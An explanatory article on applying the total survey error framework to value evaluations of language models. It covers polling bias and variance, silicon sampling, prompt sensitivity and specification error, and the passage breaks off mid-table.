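# Applying the total survey error framework to value evaluations of language models

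## Total survey error and value evaluations of language models

Total survey error is the difference between a survey estimate and the true quantity, accumulated over every stage of the survey: defining the concept, choosing the people, asking the questions, and coding and weighting the answers. Statisticians developed the idea for censuses, opinion polls and official statistics, whose producers usually quantify only sampling error, which comes from questioning a sample instead of everybody. Biemer, de Leeuw and colleagues (2017), in *Total Survey Error in Practice*, warn that margins of error are too small when they ignore the other major sources of error.

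A value evaluation is a test that elicits and scores the attitudes, opinions or values expressed by a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many of these tests borrow their questions from human surveys. *Large language models and surveys*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, cautions that the findings can be brittle because systematic biases in the models' responses confound them. Researchers can use the total survey error framework to list such biases and ask how large each one is.

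### The errors behind one poll question

For half a century American pollsters have asked people whether most people can be trusted or "you can't be too careful" with them. Silver, Keeter and colleagues (2025), in *Americans’ Trust in One Another*, report that 34% of US adults chose trust in a Pew Research Center poll of 2023–24. The poll had 36,908 respondents and a margin of error of plus or minus 0.8 percentage points (Pew Research Center, *Methodology*). When Pew offered a different alternative in February 2025, that most people *cannot* be trusted, 55% chose trust. The 21-point difference is about 26 times the margin of error, so the small margin does not show that the true share is close to 34%.

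*The total survey error framework*, a section of the online textbook *Bit by Bit*, divides survey errors into errors of representation, which concern who the researcher talks to, and errors of measurement, which concern what the researcher learns from the answers. A good estimate needs both good representation and good measurement, since even a perfect sample gives a poor estimate if the question is bad.

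On the representation side, Pew wanted to describe all US adults. Coverage error arises when the list researchers sample from omits or duplicates part of the target set. Pew drew addresses from a Postal Service file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, so up to a tenth of the country may have had no chance of an invitation. Sampling error arises because researchers use only some of the possible units, and the 0.8 points refer only to this error. Nonresponse error arises when answers are missing and the people who didn't reply differ from those who did. One in five sampled people took part. If distrustful people throw away letters from strangers more often than others do, 34% is too high, and a larger mailing would not correct it. Pew weights its data to match census figures on age, race, education and other traits, but this helps only to the extent that respondents resemble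 nonrespondents in the same group.

The measurement side starts from the construct, the concept a test should measure, here social trust. Specification error is the gap between the construct and what the items (the individual questions) actually measure. For example, "you can't be too careful" is a statement about caution, and a person can be both cautious and trusting. Measurement error arises when the question is asked and answered, from wording, order, format or response habits. Some respondents always tick the first box, for example, and Pew checks for that pattern before it analyses its panel surveys. Processing error arises after the answer is given, in extracting, coding, scoring or aggregating it. When Pew's analysts modelled who is trusting, they grouped people who skipped the question with people who answered "you can't be too careful", which is defensible but counts a skipped question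 as distrust.

Whether the jump from 34% to 55% counts as specification error or measurement error depends on the construct being measured. A researcher who wants to separate trust from a lack of caution could call the older question misspecified, while one who thinks both questions are meant to measure the same concept would attribute the difference to wording. Pew says there is no universally accepted way to measure social trust. The wording greatly changes the measured level of trust but has little effect on comparisons between groups. Much the same groups, including younger people and those with lower incomes, appear less trusting under both wordings.

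### Bias, variance and mean squared error

Imagine running the same survey 1,000 times with fresh samples. The estimates would scatter around some average. Bias is the distance from that average to the truth, and variance measures the scatter. Survey statisticians combine the two in the mean squared error, the average squared distance between estimate and truth:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

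The formula follows from splitting each estimate's error into two parts: the difference between the estimate and the average estimate, and the difference between that average and the truth. Squaring the sum of these parts produces a cross term, which averages to zero because deviations from an average cancel out.

In *Roots and Evolution Total Error*, a primer for survey researchers, Lyberg (2019) writes the bias term as the sum of biases from specification, the sampling frame (coverage), measurement, nonresponse, data processing and modelling, which is then squared. Two biases of 3 points in the same direction therefore contribute 36 squared points, rather than the 18 they would contribute if squared separately. Two 3-point biases in opposite directions cancel out, so correcting only one of them makes the estimate worse. Lyberg also rates sampling error as typically mostly variance, specification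 and frame error as mostly bias, and measurement and processing error as carrying a high risk of both.

Suppose 45% of a population trusts other people, but flaws in the address list and question wording raise the average poll result to 50%. The bias is 5 points, however large the sample.

| Respondents | Variance (squared points) | Bias² (squared points) | Root mean squared error (points) | Margin of sampling error (points) |
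|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 25 | 5.24 | ±3.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 25 | 5.02 | ±1.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.025 | 25 | 5.00 | ±0.3 |

Increasing the number of respondents a hundredfold cut the margin of error by 90% but the total error by less than 5%. A careful poll of 500 people with a bias of 1 point would have a total error of about 2.4 points, less than half that of the largest poll in the table.

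Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, make the same point about nonresponse in election polls. They propose reporting the square root of the largest mean squared error consistent with what the pollster knows. With no knowledge at all of how nonrespondents would vote, and with the estimate that makes this worst case as small as possible, the formula is

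½ × √(r²/N + (1 − r)²)

where *r* is the response rate and *N* the number of respondents. Only the first term shrinks as *N* grows. Their example is a *New York Times*/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024, which had 1,532 respondents, a response rate of about 1.4% and a published margin of 2.8 points. Put into the formula, those figures give about 49 points. That is a worst case, in which all the silent voters prefer the same candidate, and nobody believes it. The published margin, however, rests on the opposite extreme, that silence has nothing to do with preference.

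Bradley and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, found that by May 2021 a survey run through Facebook, with about 250,000 responses a week, overestimated first-dose COVID-19 vaccination by 17 percentage points. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who designed the survey, accepted in *Big data, big problems* that the level was wrong but disputed Bradley and colleagues' conclusion. They had built the survey to detect changes over time and differences between places, and a constant bias cancels when one estimate is subtracted from another. By early May, the survey's ranking of states by vaccination rate agreed well with the official one (rank correlation 0.8). The size of an error therefore depends on the estimand, the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. The same applies to language models. A bias that two models share makes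 both scores wrong but doesn't change the difference between them, while a bias that affects one model more than the other also distorts the comparison.

A poll's published margin of error leaves out noncoverage, nonresponse and measurement error, each as important as sampling error, according to Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024). Election polls can be checked against the actual votes. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 American state-level polls with the results and found a root mean squared error of 3.5 points, about twice what the usual margins imply. The 95% intervals contained the result for only 73% of Senate polls. Polls of the same race also tended to miss in the same direction, by about 2 points on average, so averaging them would not have removed the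 error.

The factor of two has become a popular rule of thumb, but it should not be used as one. In the discussion under the blog post *Survey Statistics* (2026), Andrew Gelman, who co-wrote the study, agreed that treating it as a general principle is problematic because bias does not usually scale with sample size. Surveys of social trust and evaluations of a language model's values also have no equivalent of an election result against which to measure their error.

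### Where the framework came from

Modern survey sampling goes back to Jerzy Neyman's 1934 theory. *The Roots and Evolution of the Total Survey Error Concept*, by Lyberg and Stukel, describes this theory as the first building block of survey methodology. It lets a researcher calculate sampling error from the design alone, but its conclusions hold only if all other errors are very small. According to Lyberg, statisticians questioned that assumption early but promoted the theory anyway because probability sampling was not yet accepted. In 1944, W. Edwards Deming listed 13 factors that affect the usefulness of a survey, including nonresponse, interviewer effects and processing mistakes. He left out coverage and did not use the term "total survey error". Around 1960, Morris Hansen and his colleagues developed statistical models of the combined error.

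Robert Groves and his co-authors later drew the diagram that most textbooks now use, with one branch running from the construct to the edited data and the other from the target population to the weighted respondents. Groves and Lyberg (2010), in *Total survey error*, call the framework the central organizing structure of survey methodology. They concede that most surveys never estimate the separate components of error, because the designs needed to do so are burdensome, and they see the framework's lasting value in planning, where researchers have to balance errors against costs. The handbook edited by Biemer and colleagues includes a chapter on "Total Twitter Error", which replaces some of the survey errors with others that apply to searches of social media posts. More recently, researchers have adapted the framework to language models.

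### From a question to a score

A language model calculates the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. It writes by drawing one token, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. Most publicly used models have also gone through instruction tuning, which is further training on example requests and good replies. This teaches a model to answer a question where it might otherwise just continue the text.

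*The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviews the research on value evaluations and divides the procedure into input, model, output and evaluation. To ask the trust question, for example, a researcher puts it in a prompt, the text that the model receives, perhaps with the two answers labelled A and B and an instruction to choose one. Some researchers add a persona, such as the age, sex and party of an imagined respondent. Some add a few example questions with the answers filled in, but most give no examples.

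Researchers can then obtain an answer in two main ways. One is to read the token probabilities directly. Suppose the model assigns 60% to "A" (most people can be trusted) as the next token, 30% to "B" and 10% to everything else. The researcher can record A because it is the most probable answer, or rescale the figures for A and B to sum to 100% and record two-thirds for trust. This method requires access to the probabilities, which not every company provides, and it assumes that the first token determines the answer.

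The other way is to have the model generate a reply. The reply then depends on the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before each draw, so many researchers use repeated sampling, putting the same prompt to the model many times and recording how often each answer comes up. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, so if replies begin with the answer letter, about 67% of the usable replies in the example would give the trust answer. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds of two to one become four to one, and the share rises to 80%. At zero, the model always produces the most probable token, and the share is 100%. The model and the question are the same in all three cases, so reporting "the model's level of trust" without the temperature leaves unclear which quantity the number estimates.

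A written reply also needs coding. It may contain the choice A followed by three sentences of qualification, or it may say only that the answer depends on the people involved. Researchers have coded replies by searching the text for an answer letter, using human coders, training a classifier on hand-coded replies, or having a second language model, called an LLM judge, classify them. The last step converts the codes to numbers and combines them across items into a score.

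Choices made in an evaluation affect its results. Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025), in *QSTN*, generated more than 40 million survey responses with language models and found that both question structure and the method of obtaining answers significantly affected how well the answers matched those of people. Differences in these choices may be one reason why published findings conflict. Ma and colleagues cite Talat and colleagues, who concluded that models' moral values fluctuate, and Fraser and colleagues, who found them consistently in line with the training data.

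### Three kinds of value evaluation

Some evaluations score answers with a key, a fixed rule that converts each answer into points. The Political Compass, an online test, uses agreement and disagreement with political statements to place respondents on an economic axis and a social axis. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which psychologists developed, yields scores for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. A key makes scoring cheap and repeatable. But these keys were designed for human respondents, and an answer that indicates loyalty in a person may not indicate it in a model.

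Other evaluations compare a model's answers with those that people gave to the same questions. Researchers have taken items from the World Values Survey, which covers many countries, and from Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, the source of a widely used question set called OpinionQA. The score measures agreement or distance between the two sets of answers. One common choice is the 1-Wasserstein distance, which multiplies the probability moved along the answer scale by how far it moves, and takes the smallest total that turns one distribution of answers into the other. If a model chooses trust 67% of the time and Americans do so 34% of the time, the distance on this two-point scale is 0.33. This method needs no answer key, but the human figure has its own total survey error, which affects the comparison. For the March 2025 wave of the American Trends Panel, Pew reports a cumulative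 response rate of 3%, which accounts for refusals at recruitment and later dropouts.

Scenario-based evaluations describe a situation and record what the model would do or advise. Each item in the MoralChoice dataset, for example, offers two possible actions, and the researcher infers from the choices which moral rules the model favours. Scenarios are closer to the way people consult a chatbot than requests to agree or disagree with a slogan. They also add details, such as who is involved and what is at stake, that can affect the answer for reasons unrelated to the value in question. Scenario-based evaluations overlap with the keyed tests. The Defining Issues Test, which psychologists devised in the 1970s to assess moral reasoning and which researchers have since given to language models, presents dilemmas and scores the responses by a published rule.

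## How each survey error appears when the respondent is a model

Pew's trust poll had 36,908 respondents. A researcher who asks one model the same question 36,908 times gets as many answers, but it is less clear how many respondents there are. Coverage and sampling error mean different things depending on whether the researcher is sampling questions, runs of a program or imitations of people.

### One respondent, a distribution of answers or a population

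The simplest approach is to treat the model as one respondent who answers many questions. The questions are the sample, and the researcher generalises from them to others that could have measured the same value. Suppose a model gives the trusting answer 67% of the time on average across a large pool of trust questions, with a standard deviation of 30 points between questions. If a researcher draws 20 of the questions and asks each once, the resulting average has a standard error (its typical distance from the average for the whole pool) of about 10.5 points. Asking each question 1,000 times reduces the standard error to 6.7 points. Further repetition barely reduces it, because the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 20 questions.

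Another approach takes the distribution of answers to a single prompt as the quantity of interest, such as 67% for trust and 33% for caution. The repeated runs are then the sample, and more runs give a more precise estimate. If the company provides token probabilities, the researcher can often read the distribution directly, with no sampling error. Interpreting the distribution is harder. Ma and colleagues borrow a description of language models as a "superposition of perspectives", since the training text came from a great many people. On that view, the 67% might reflect how often trusting and cautious sentiments occur in the text. It might equally reflect an ambiguous question or a tendency to start replies with the letter A, and it does not measure the share of any group of people who favor trust.

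In silicon sampling, researchers use the model as a stand-in for a human population. They write personas, ask the model to answer as each one, and analyse the replies as if they came from a survey. Their aim is to estimate a fact about people, such as the share of US adults who trust others. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) separates this aim from evaluating the values a model reflects, although researchers use the World Values Survey for both. If a model chooses trust 67% of the time, that figure describes its own behaviour exactly but may be a badly wrong estimate for Americans.

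Models have so far been poor stand-ins for human survey respondents. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) reports for Pew Research Center that synthetic surveys estimated the public mood badly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that the simulated respondents exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada and found that the models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than using the survey's overall average for every group.

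A simulated sample can match the overall share of people who gave each answer and still misrepresent the individual respondents. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) represented each person in two American surveys by 100 answers and measured how far each real person was from the most similar simulated one. In their main settings, all six models did worse than a crude method that drew each answer separately from the human totals, ignoring how one person's answers fit together.

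### Why repeated runs are not a population

People with the same age, income and country still disagree, and repeated runs of the same prompt can also produce different answers. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, tested whether these two kinds of variation are equivalent. They built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each based on one real participant in the European Social Survey. Each persona listed 31 attributes of that participant: country, nine facts about their life, such as age and health, and 21 personal values. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash then answered 15 attitude questions that the participant had also answered, including the trust question on a scale from 0 to 10.

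Because the design was matched, a regression could split the variation in answers into a part predicted by the persona and a residual. The residual covers everything the 31 attributes miss, including personal history, passing moods and measurement error. With the total human variance set to 1, the persona predicted 0.19 of the variance among the real people and left 0.81. On the same scale, the persona predicted 0.47 for GPT-5-mini and left only 0.15. The model's answers stayed close to a typical answer for each profile, whereas the answers of real people with that profile would have varied widely.

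To see whether repetition would restore the scatter, Suchecki and Florès asked GPT-5-mini the 15 questions three times for each of 1,000 personas, with no memory between calls. The variance between repetitions averaged 0.098, or 12% of the human residual of 0.808. It ranged from 4.5% of the residual for life satisfaction to 31.5% for the statement that a country needs loyalty towards its leaders. These figures come from one small 2025 model at its default temperature, and other models could well produce different ones. A higher temperature would add variation, but not the kind that distinguishes people. A distrustful person tends to be distrustful again next week and on related questions, while the random part of a model's answer does not carry over to the next call.

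Repeating the question also does not reduce bias. On the trust question, Gemini's average answer was 0.56 human standard deviations below that of the matched people, and GPT-5-mini's was 0.49 above it. A researcher would therefore underestimate Europeans' trust with Gemini and overestimate it with GPT-5-mini.

Counting every simulated answer as a person makes the results look too precise. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) gives an example in which a panel of 500 synthetic respondents contained as few as 57 distinct prompts for some questions. If the true share giving an answer is 50%, chance alone produces an average error of 1.8 percentage points with 500 independent respondents, but 5.3 with 57. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Survey Simulations* (2025), Huang, Wu and Wang found that using too many simulated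 responses produces confidence sets that are too narrow and often miss the human value. They therefore limit the number of responses according to how well the simulation matches people.

Stable results are also weak evidence of accuracy. *Consistently Wrong*, a 2026 post on the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, describes a test in which Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr ran a survey on plant-based meat in three weekly waves with people and with three families of models. The synthetic samples became surprisingly good at reproducing their own results, but not equally good at reproducing the human answers. Agreement between different models does not prove accuracy either, since it can hide an error they all share (*Wrong Together*, 2026). When researchers compare two countries, however, any part of that error that is the same in both cancels out, as the constant bias in the Facebook vaccination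 survey did.

For most value evaluations, the model is best treated as one respondent whose answer to each item is a distribution. The items and prompt variants are the sample, and the runs measure each distribution. A researcher who asks 20 items in 5 wordings with 10 runs each should report those three numbers, because "1,000 responses" suggests more precision than the design has.

### The errors side by side

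The table applies the survey error categories to a value evaluation of a language model. It includes adjustment error, which arises when weighting or another correction fails to fix an earlier error or adds a new one.

| Error | In a human survey | In a value evaluation | Visible symptom | Mainly bias or variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The questions do not match the concept | Items written for people measure something else in a model, such as caution instead of trust | Two tests of the same value rank models differently | Bias |
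| Coverage | The list of people omits or duplicates part of the population | The pool of items, situations or languages omits some that the conclusion refers to | Adding a language or topic shifts the score | Bias |
| Sampling | The survey questions only some of the people on the list | The test uses only some of the possible items and prompt variants | A fresh draw of items changes the score | Variance |
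| Nonresponse | People decline the survey or skip questions | The model refuses, avoids choosing, or returns nothing usable | Usable answers are scarcer for some topics or models | Bias |
| Measurement | Wording, order, the interviewer or a habit alters the answer | Wording, option order, labels or format alters the answer | Reversing the options changes the choice | Bias with one fixed prompt, variance across several |
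| Processing | Staff or software miscode the answers | A text search, probability reading or LLM judge assigns the wrong code | Two judges code the same reply differently | Both |
| Adjustment | Weights fail to repair the sample or distort it | Weights on items or languages, or corrections taken from human data, distort the score | A different reasonable weighting changes the conclusion | Bias, plus variance if a few items carry most of the weight |

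Whether an error acts as bias or variance depends partly on the evaluation's design. *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (2025) altered World Values Survey questions in ten ways and found that all nine models tested favoured the last option listed. If an evaluation always lists the trusting answer last, this tendency biases the trust score upwards in every run. If the researcher shuffles the options, the same tendency raises some answers and lowers others, and most of its effect averages out. The models still have the tendency, however, and where it is strong, the averaged answers may contain little information about their values. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found that the order and labels of the options largely determined the survey answers of 43 earlier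 models.

Nonresponse changes more than any other survey error. The biggest source of missing data in opinion polls is people who ignore the invitation or can't be reached, and this almost vanishes when the respondent is a model. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) reports the outcome of 9,000 planned answers from three models: 8,911 valid answers, 70 malformed ones, 12 technical failures, 5 cases of item nonresponse, 2 invalid values and no refusals. The gaps were not random. All four groups of answers with low validity came from DeepSeek playing older people under one framing of the question. Loneliness is a mild topic, and a question about abortion or a living politician could produce many more refusals.

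Processing error, by contrast, becomes harder to separate from measurement error. A person who ticks a box has answered before anyone codes the answer, but the method of getting a codable answer from a model often changes what the model produces. *Survey Response Generation* (2026) compared eight such methods across ten models and, like Kreutner and colleagues, found that the choice of method significantly affected how closely the models' answers matched human ones. As a practical rule, the error belongs to measurement if an instruction to output only a letter changes the reply, and to processing if a program misreads a finished reply.

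Adjustment error is easy to overlook because adjustment is supposed to reduce error. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) tests adjustment against known answers by treating the respondents to a 2017 American health survey as a complete population. The researchers drew repeated 10% samples and combined them with predictions from a program trained on earlier years. With the predictions alone, the largest bias was 0.049 in standardised units. Correcting the predictions with the sampled answers, but without the survey's weights, increased it to 0.104, while the same correction with the weights reduced it to 0.006.

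Weights that suit people may have no meaning for a model. Suchecki and Florès left their main analysis unweighted, partly because applying the human survey's weights would have assumed that models and people share errors of representation. The survey gives extra weight to some groups because their members are less likely to take part, but a language model can be run whenever a researcher calls it. Researchers also weight results in evaluations without personas, often without noticing. If a test has 50 items in English and 5 in Swahili, a plain average gives English ten times the weight, which is an odd choice if the conclusion is about users in both languages.

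The table does not rank the errors by size. Measurements that compare the sizes of different errors are recent even for human surveys. *The Anatomy and Evolution of Survey Error* reports the first decomposition that puts coverage, nonresponse and measurement error on a common scale.

### Earlier adaptations of the framework

Researchers have adapted total survey error to several kinds of digital data, tailoring each version to its purpose. *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) covers digital traces, the posts, clicks and page views that people leave on online platforms. These people aren't answering survey questions, so the framework needs new categories. For example, a researcher who measures approval of President Trump by collecting posts with the word "Trump" will include some about Melania Trump and about trump cards, and miss those that say only "the president". Sen and colleagues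 call this trace selection error. Their platform affordances error covers the effects of a site's design and norms, such as terse posts caused by a character limit.

A chatbot's hidden instructions and safety filters plausibly correspond to those affordances, because they are set before anyone asks a question and shape its replies. Otherwise, TED-On is a poor fit for value evaluations. It was designed for generalizing from platform users to a wider human population, and it offers little guidance on wording questions or listing answer options, which a value evaluation must do.

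Ma and colleagues address value evaluations, and their division into input, model, output and evaluation covers most of the places where error can enter. But they use it to classify methods, not errors. They recommend extensive robustness tests, in which researchers vary the prompt and check whether the answers change, but they do not explain how to combine the results into a total or how to judge whether the items cover the value. They are also ambivalent about whether the model is one respondent or many. Their phrase "superposition of perspectives" suggests many, but they also adopt the sociologist Manfred Max Bergman's definition of an attitude, which requires an object, an act of evaluation and an agent who evaluates, and they name the language model as the agent.

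*Total Simulated Survey Error* (September 2026), by Sen, Ahnert and colleagues, concerns silicon sampling. Suchecki and Florès describe its framework as following a simulation from design to result and assigning error to each design stage. In a case study of voting in the 2024 US election, the design choice that affected performance most strongly and consistently was whether to include political attitudes, such as party identification, in the persona. This finding is useful for predicting votes but has limited relevance to a value evaluation, where the researcher wants to learn about the model and may use no personas.

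*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) introduces Total Evaluation Error, a method for estimating how much of the variation in a score comes from the choice of items, prompts, judges and other parts of the evaluation. It covers reliability, meaning whether the score would hold up if the researcher had made those choices differently. It does not test whether the judges are correct or whether the items cover the construct, which Messing leaves to outside evidence. If every item, prompt and judge biases the score in the same direction, their results will agree and the method will report a small error.

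*Responsible AI Integration In Survey Research* (2026), by a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, also applies total survey error to AI. It covers AI tools used in surveys of people, so it addresses the quality of the human data. None of these frameworks is enough by itself for a value evaluation. Messing's comes closest to accounting for all the variance, but evaluators still need the older survey methods of expert review and comparison with independent evidence for specification and coverage error, which are mainly biases.

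### Where a model differs from a human respondent

Researchers can measure random variation in a model's answers directly by asking the same question in separate sessions, because a new session carries no memory of the previous one. In the repeated calls to GPT-5-mini, 70.5% of pairs of answers were identical, and differences between calls made up 17.5% of the variance in its answers. A person asked the same question ten times in an afternoon would remember earlier answers and try to be consistent or lose patience. Survey methodologists therefore usually have to estimate the equivalent human figure from interviews weeks apart, so real changes of opinion may be mixed in with the random variation.

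An evaluation that uses only fresh sessions has a coverage error if it draws conclusions about ordinary use, because people often talk to chatbots in long conversations. Some products also store information about the user between sessions.

A person interviewed in 2024 and again in 2026 may have new opinions but is still the same person, whereas a product name may refer to a different model from one month to the next. A company can also change a model without renaming it. TED-On includes a related problem, system drift, in which changes to a platform make measurements from different years hard to compare. Researchers can guard against such changes by specifying a dated version of the model and checking that it still behaves the same way. Suchecki and Florès collected their main answers from GPT-5-mini starting on 19 October 2026 and repeated some of the questions on 27 and 28 October. The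 answers matched in 69.9% of cases, compared with 70.5% for repeated calls, so there was no sign that the model had changed. A trend line for "ChatGPT" over several years would still compare different systems, much like a panel survey that replaced its members without reporting it.

The most basic difference between a model and a human respondent may be that the model has no attitude for the question to reveal. But the political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued in 1992 that people often have no ready-made opinion either and answer from whatever considerations come to mind, which explains why their answers vary with the wording and order of the questions. Still, a person's considerations come from one life, and the person acts on them outside the interview. A model's answers draw on the writing of many people, and further training and the prompt determine which of their views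 appear.

### Can there be an error without a true value?

Sen and colleagues, like earlier survey methodologists, define error as the difference from a true value. One objection to applying this definition to models is that a model may have no true level of trust. If so, when one prompt yields 80% trusting answers and another yields 54%, neither figure is wrong, and calling either one biased makes it sound like a scientific measurement when it measures nothing.

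The statistician Ben Recht raises a related doubt about opinion polls in *Frontiers in Making up People* (2026). He argues that a measurement must refer to a construct that exists and can be quantified, whereas a forecast predicts a future outcome. A ballot count is something definite to predict. The percentage of likely voters who "would vote" for a candidate today is much less real, and a language model's trust in strangers seems even less real.

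Survey error is harder to estimate when no true value exists than when the true value is unknown. Census agencies regularly face unknown true values, and *A Total Statistical Error Framework for Comparing Census Data Collection Methods* (2026) describes the usual solution, a follow-up survey that establishes reliable reference values for a random sample of people. The weighted share of census records that match these values estimates the census's accuracy. This works because a person's age or address is a fact that careful follow-up can discover, whereas more careful questioning of a language model would only produce more answers from the same model.

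The best reply to the objection gives up the search for a hidden attitude and defines the target as expected behaviour over stated conditions. For the trust question, the estimand could be the average probability that a named model version gives the trusting answer:

θ = Σ *w*(c) × *p*(c)

Each condition *c* is a combination of item, wording, option order, language and setting. The probability of the trusting answer under that condition is *p*(c), and *w*(c) is the weight the researcher gives the condition, with the weights summing to 1. The target θ is the weighted average of *p*(c). Suppose the conditions differ only in option order, the two orders have equal weight, and the model chooses trust 80% of the time when that option comes first and 54% when it comes second. Then θ is 67%. A researcher who always lists trust first will get about 80%, a bias of 13 points that more runs would not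 reduce. Bias and variance have their ordinary statistical meaning here, and using them doesn't require deciding whether the model has beliefs. By Recht's standard, such a frequency is closer to a count of ballots than to a measurement of a state of mind.

Psychologists adopted much the same solution for people. Classical test theory writes an observed score as *X* = *T* + *E*, a true score plus an error. In their 1968 textbook, Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick defined *T* as the average score a person would obtain over imaginary independent repetitions of the test, a definition that doesn't rely on a hidden fact about the person's mind. They illustrated it with a thought experiment by the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld, in which someone washes a man's brain after each answer and asks him the same question again. Researchers can run this experiment on a language model by starting a new session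 for each repetition.

Under this definition, the researcher's choices help determine the true value. If 90% of real users saw the version with trust listed first, the weights would change, θ would rise to 77.4%, and the bias of the one-order test would fall to 2.6 points. A researcher could even define the target as the answer to one exact prompt, which would rule out wording and order bias but make the result of little use to anyone else. The researcher therefore has to base the conditions on the conclusion the study is meant to support, and should state them before seeing the scores.

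One way to choose is to follow Messing, who treats items and prompt variants as random draws, so the target covers others that might have been drawn, and treats the model and temperature as fixed, so the result applies only to those tested. Prompt variants qualify only if they measure the same construct, which rules out changes to the task, the answer format or the amount of reasoning. Because of that requirement, part of the objection still applies. Repeated testing can establish that a model gives the trusting answer 67% of the time under the stated conditions, but not that "trust" is the right name for this behaviour or that the model would act trustingly when given a task.

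## Defining the value to be measured: specification error

A researcher can make a specification error before asking any questions, and repeating or translating the questions will not correct it. For example, a model could endorse equality whenever someone asks about it but rarely choose it over a competing goal, and it could suggest lower salaries to women than to men. Whether that model values equality depends on which of these behaviors the researcher wanted to measure.

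### From a question to an estimand

"Equality" can mean equal treatment, equal opportunity or equal incomes, and survey items cover different ones. One item in the Portrait Values Questionnaire describes someone who wants equal treatment and equal opportunities for everybody, and asks respondents how much that person is like them. The World Values Survey asks whether incomes should be more equal or whether individual effort needs greater incentives. A person can identify with the portrait and also want greater incentives, so an average of the two items would be hard to interpret.

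One question is rarely enough to measure a value. Ma and colleagues adopt Bergman's definition of a value as the evaluation of "an array of objects by a group of agents", whereas an attitude concerns one object. By that definition, a question about income tax measures an attitude, and testing equality as a value requires questions about several matters, such as pay, schools and courts. The "group of agents" part of the definition fits a single model poorly, so anyone testing one model has to drop it.

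Once the construct is clear, the researcher must also specify the model version, the situations, the languages and the answer format. The table lists three estimands that "the model values equality" could mean.

| Meaning | Estimand | Suitable items |
|---|---|---|
| It endorses equality | The average rating, from 1 to 6, that a dated model version gives to statements favouring equal treatment, in new conversations, with English, Hindi and Spanish weighted equally | Questionnaire portraits and statements to agree or disagree with |
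| It chooses equality over other goals | The probability that the same version picks the equal-treatment option when the alternative serves efficiency or loyalty, across work, school and family dilemmas in the same languages | Forced choices between two defensible options, shown in both orders |
| It treats people equally | The average difference in the salary that the same version recommends in written advice when two requests differ only in the applicant's sex, across a stated list of occupations and the same languages | Matched pairs of ordinary requests |

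Suppose a model averages 5.6 on the statements, picks the equal option in 45% of the dilemmas and recommends salaries 3% lower for women. All three figures can be correct, and a researcher who measured only the first would have little basis for predicting the other two.

A model's stated intentions can even correlate negatively with its behavior. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about their intentions and then gave them tasks in the same conversation. One task was a version of the Implicit Association Test, which measures stereotyped pairings of words and social groups. Models that stated a stronger intention to sort without bias tended to sort in a more stereotyped way. The average correlation between stated intention and unbiased sorting was −0.59. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected a negative correlation because people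 who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same pattern.

An evaluation's situations need as much care as its wording. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) presents each item in 625 backgrounds, one for each combination of four contextual features with five levels each. An unweighted average over these backgrounds describes ordinary use only if all 625 come up equally often, which is unlikely.

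Researchers who compare a model's values with a community's must also choose which measure of the community's values to use. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) separates what members of a community value themselves from what they think their community values. For example, most people in a country might favour equality but believe that their neighbours do not. A model could then match one set of answers but not the other, so whether it was "aligned with the country's values" would depend on which set the researcher used.

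### Whether answers cluster as they do in people

A psychologist can measure a broad value with three short items because people who agree with one tend to agree with the others, and because their answers are somewhat related to their behaviour. A researcher who gives the same items to a language model assumes that both are also true of the model. In psychology, construct validity is evidence that a test measures its intended concept, and criterion validity is the test's agreement with an outside measure such as behaviour.

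According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), researchers most often study models' values using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. It arranges values in a circle. Neighbours, such as self-direction and stimulation, are compatible, while values on opposite sides, such as self-direction and conformity, conflict. In human samples, those who rate one value highly usually rate its neighbours highly too and the opposite values lower.

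Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, looked for this circle in the answers of six models, including GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.1. They used a 57-item version of the PVQ that measures 19 values with three items each, and gave each model all the items in one prompt. They repeated this 300 times for each of five kinds of prompt, at two temperatures.

They calculated the correlation between every pair of values across the 300 runs. They then placed the 19 values on a flat map, with strongly correlated values close together, and rotated and shifted it to fit a map made from the answers of 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. Finally, they added up the squared distances between each value's positions on the two maps. A sum of zero would mean a perfect match.

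| Prompt | Added instruction | Distance from the human map |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | 0.42–0.92 |
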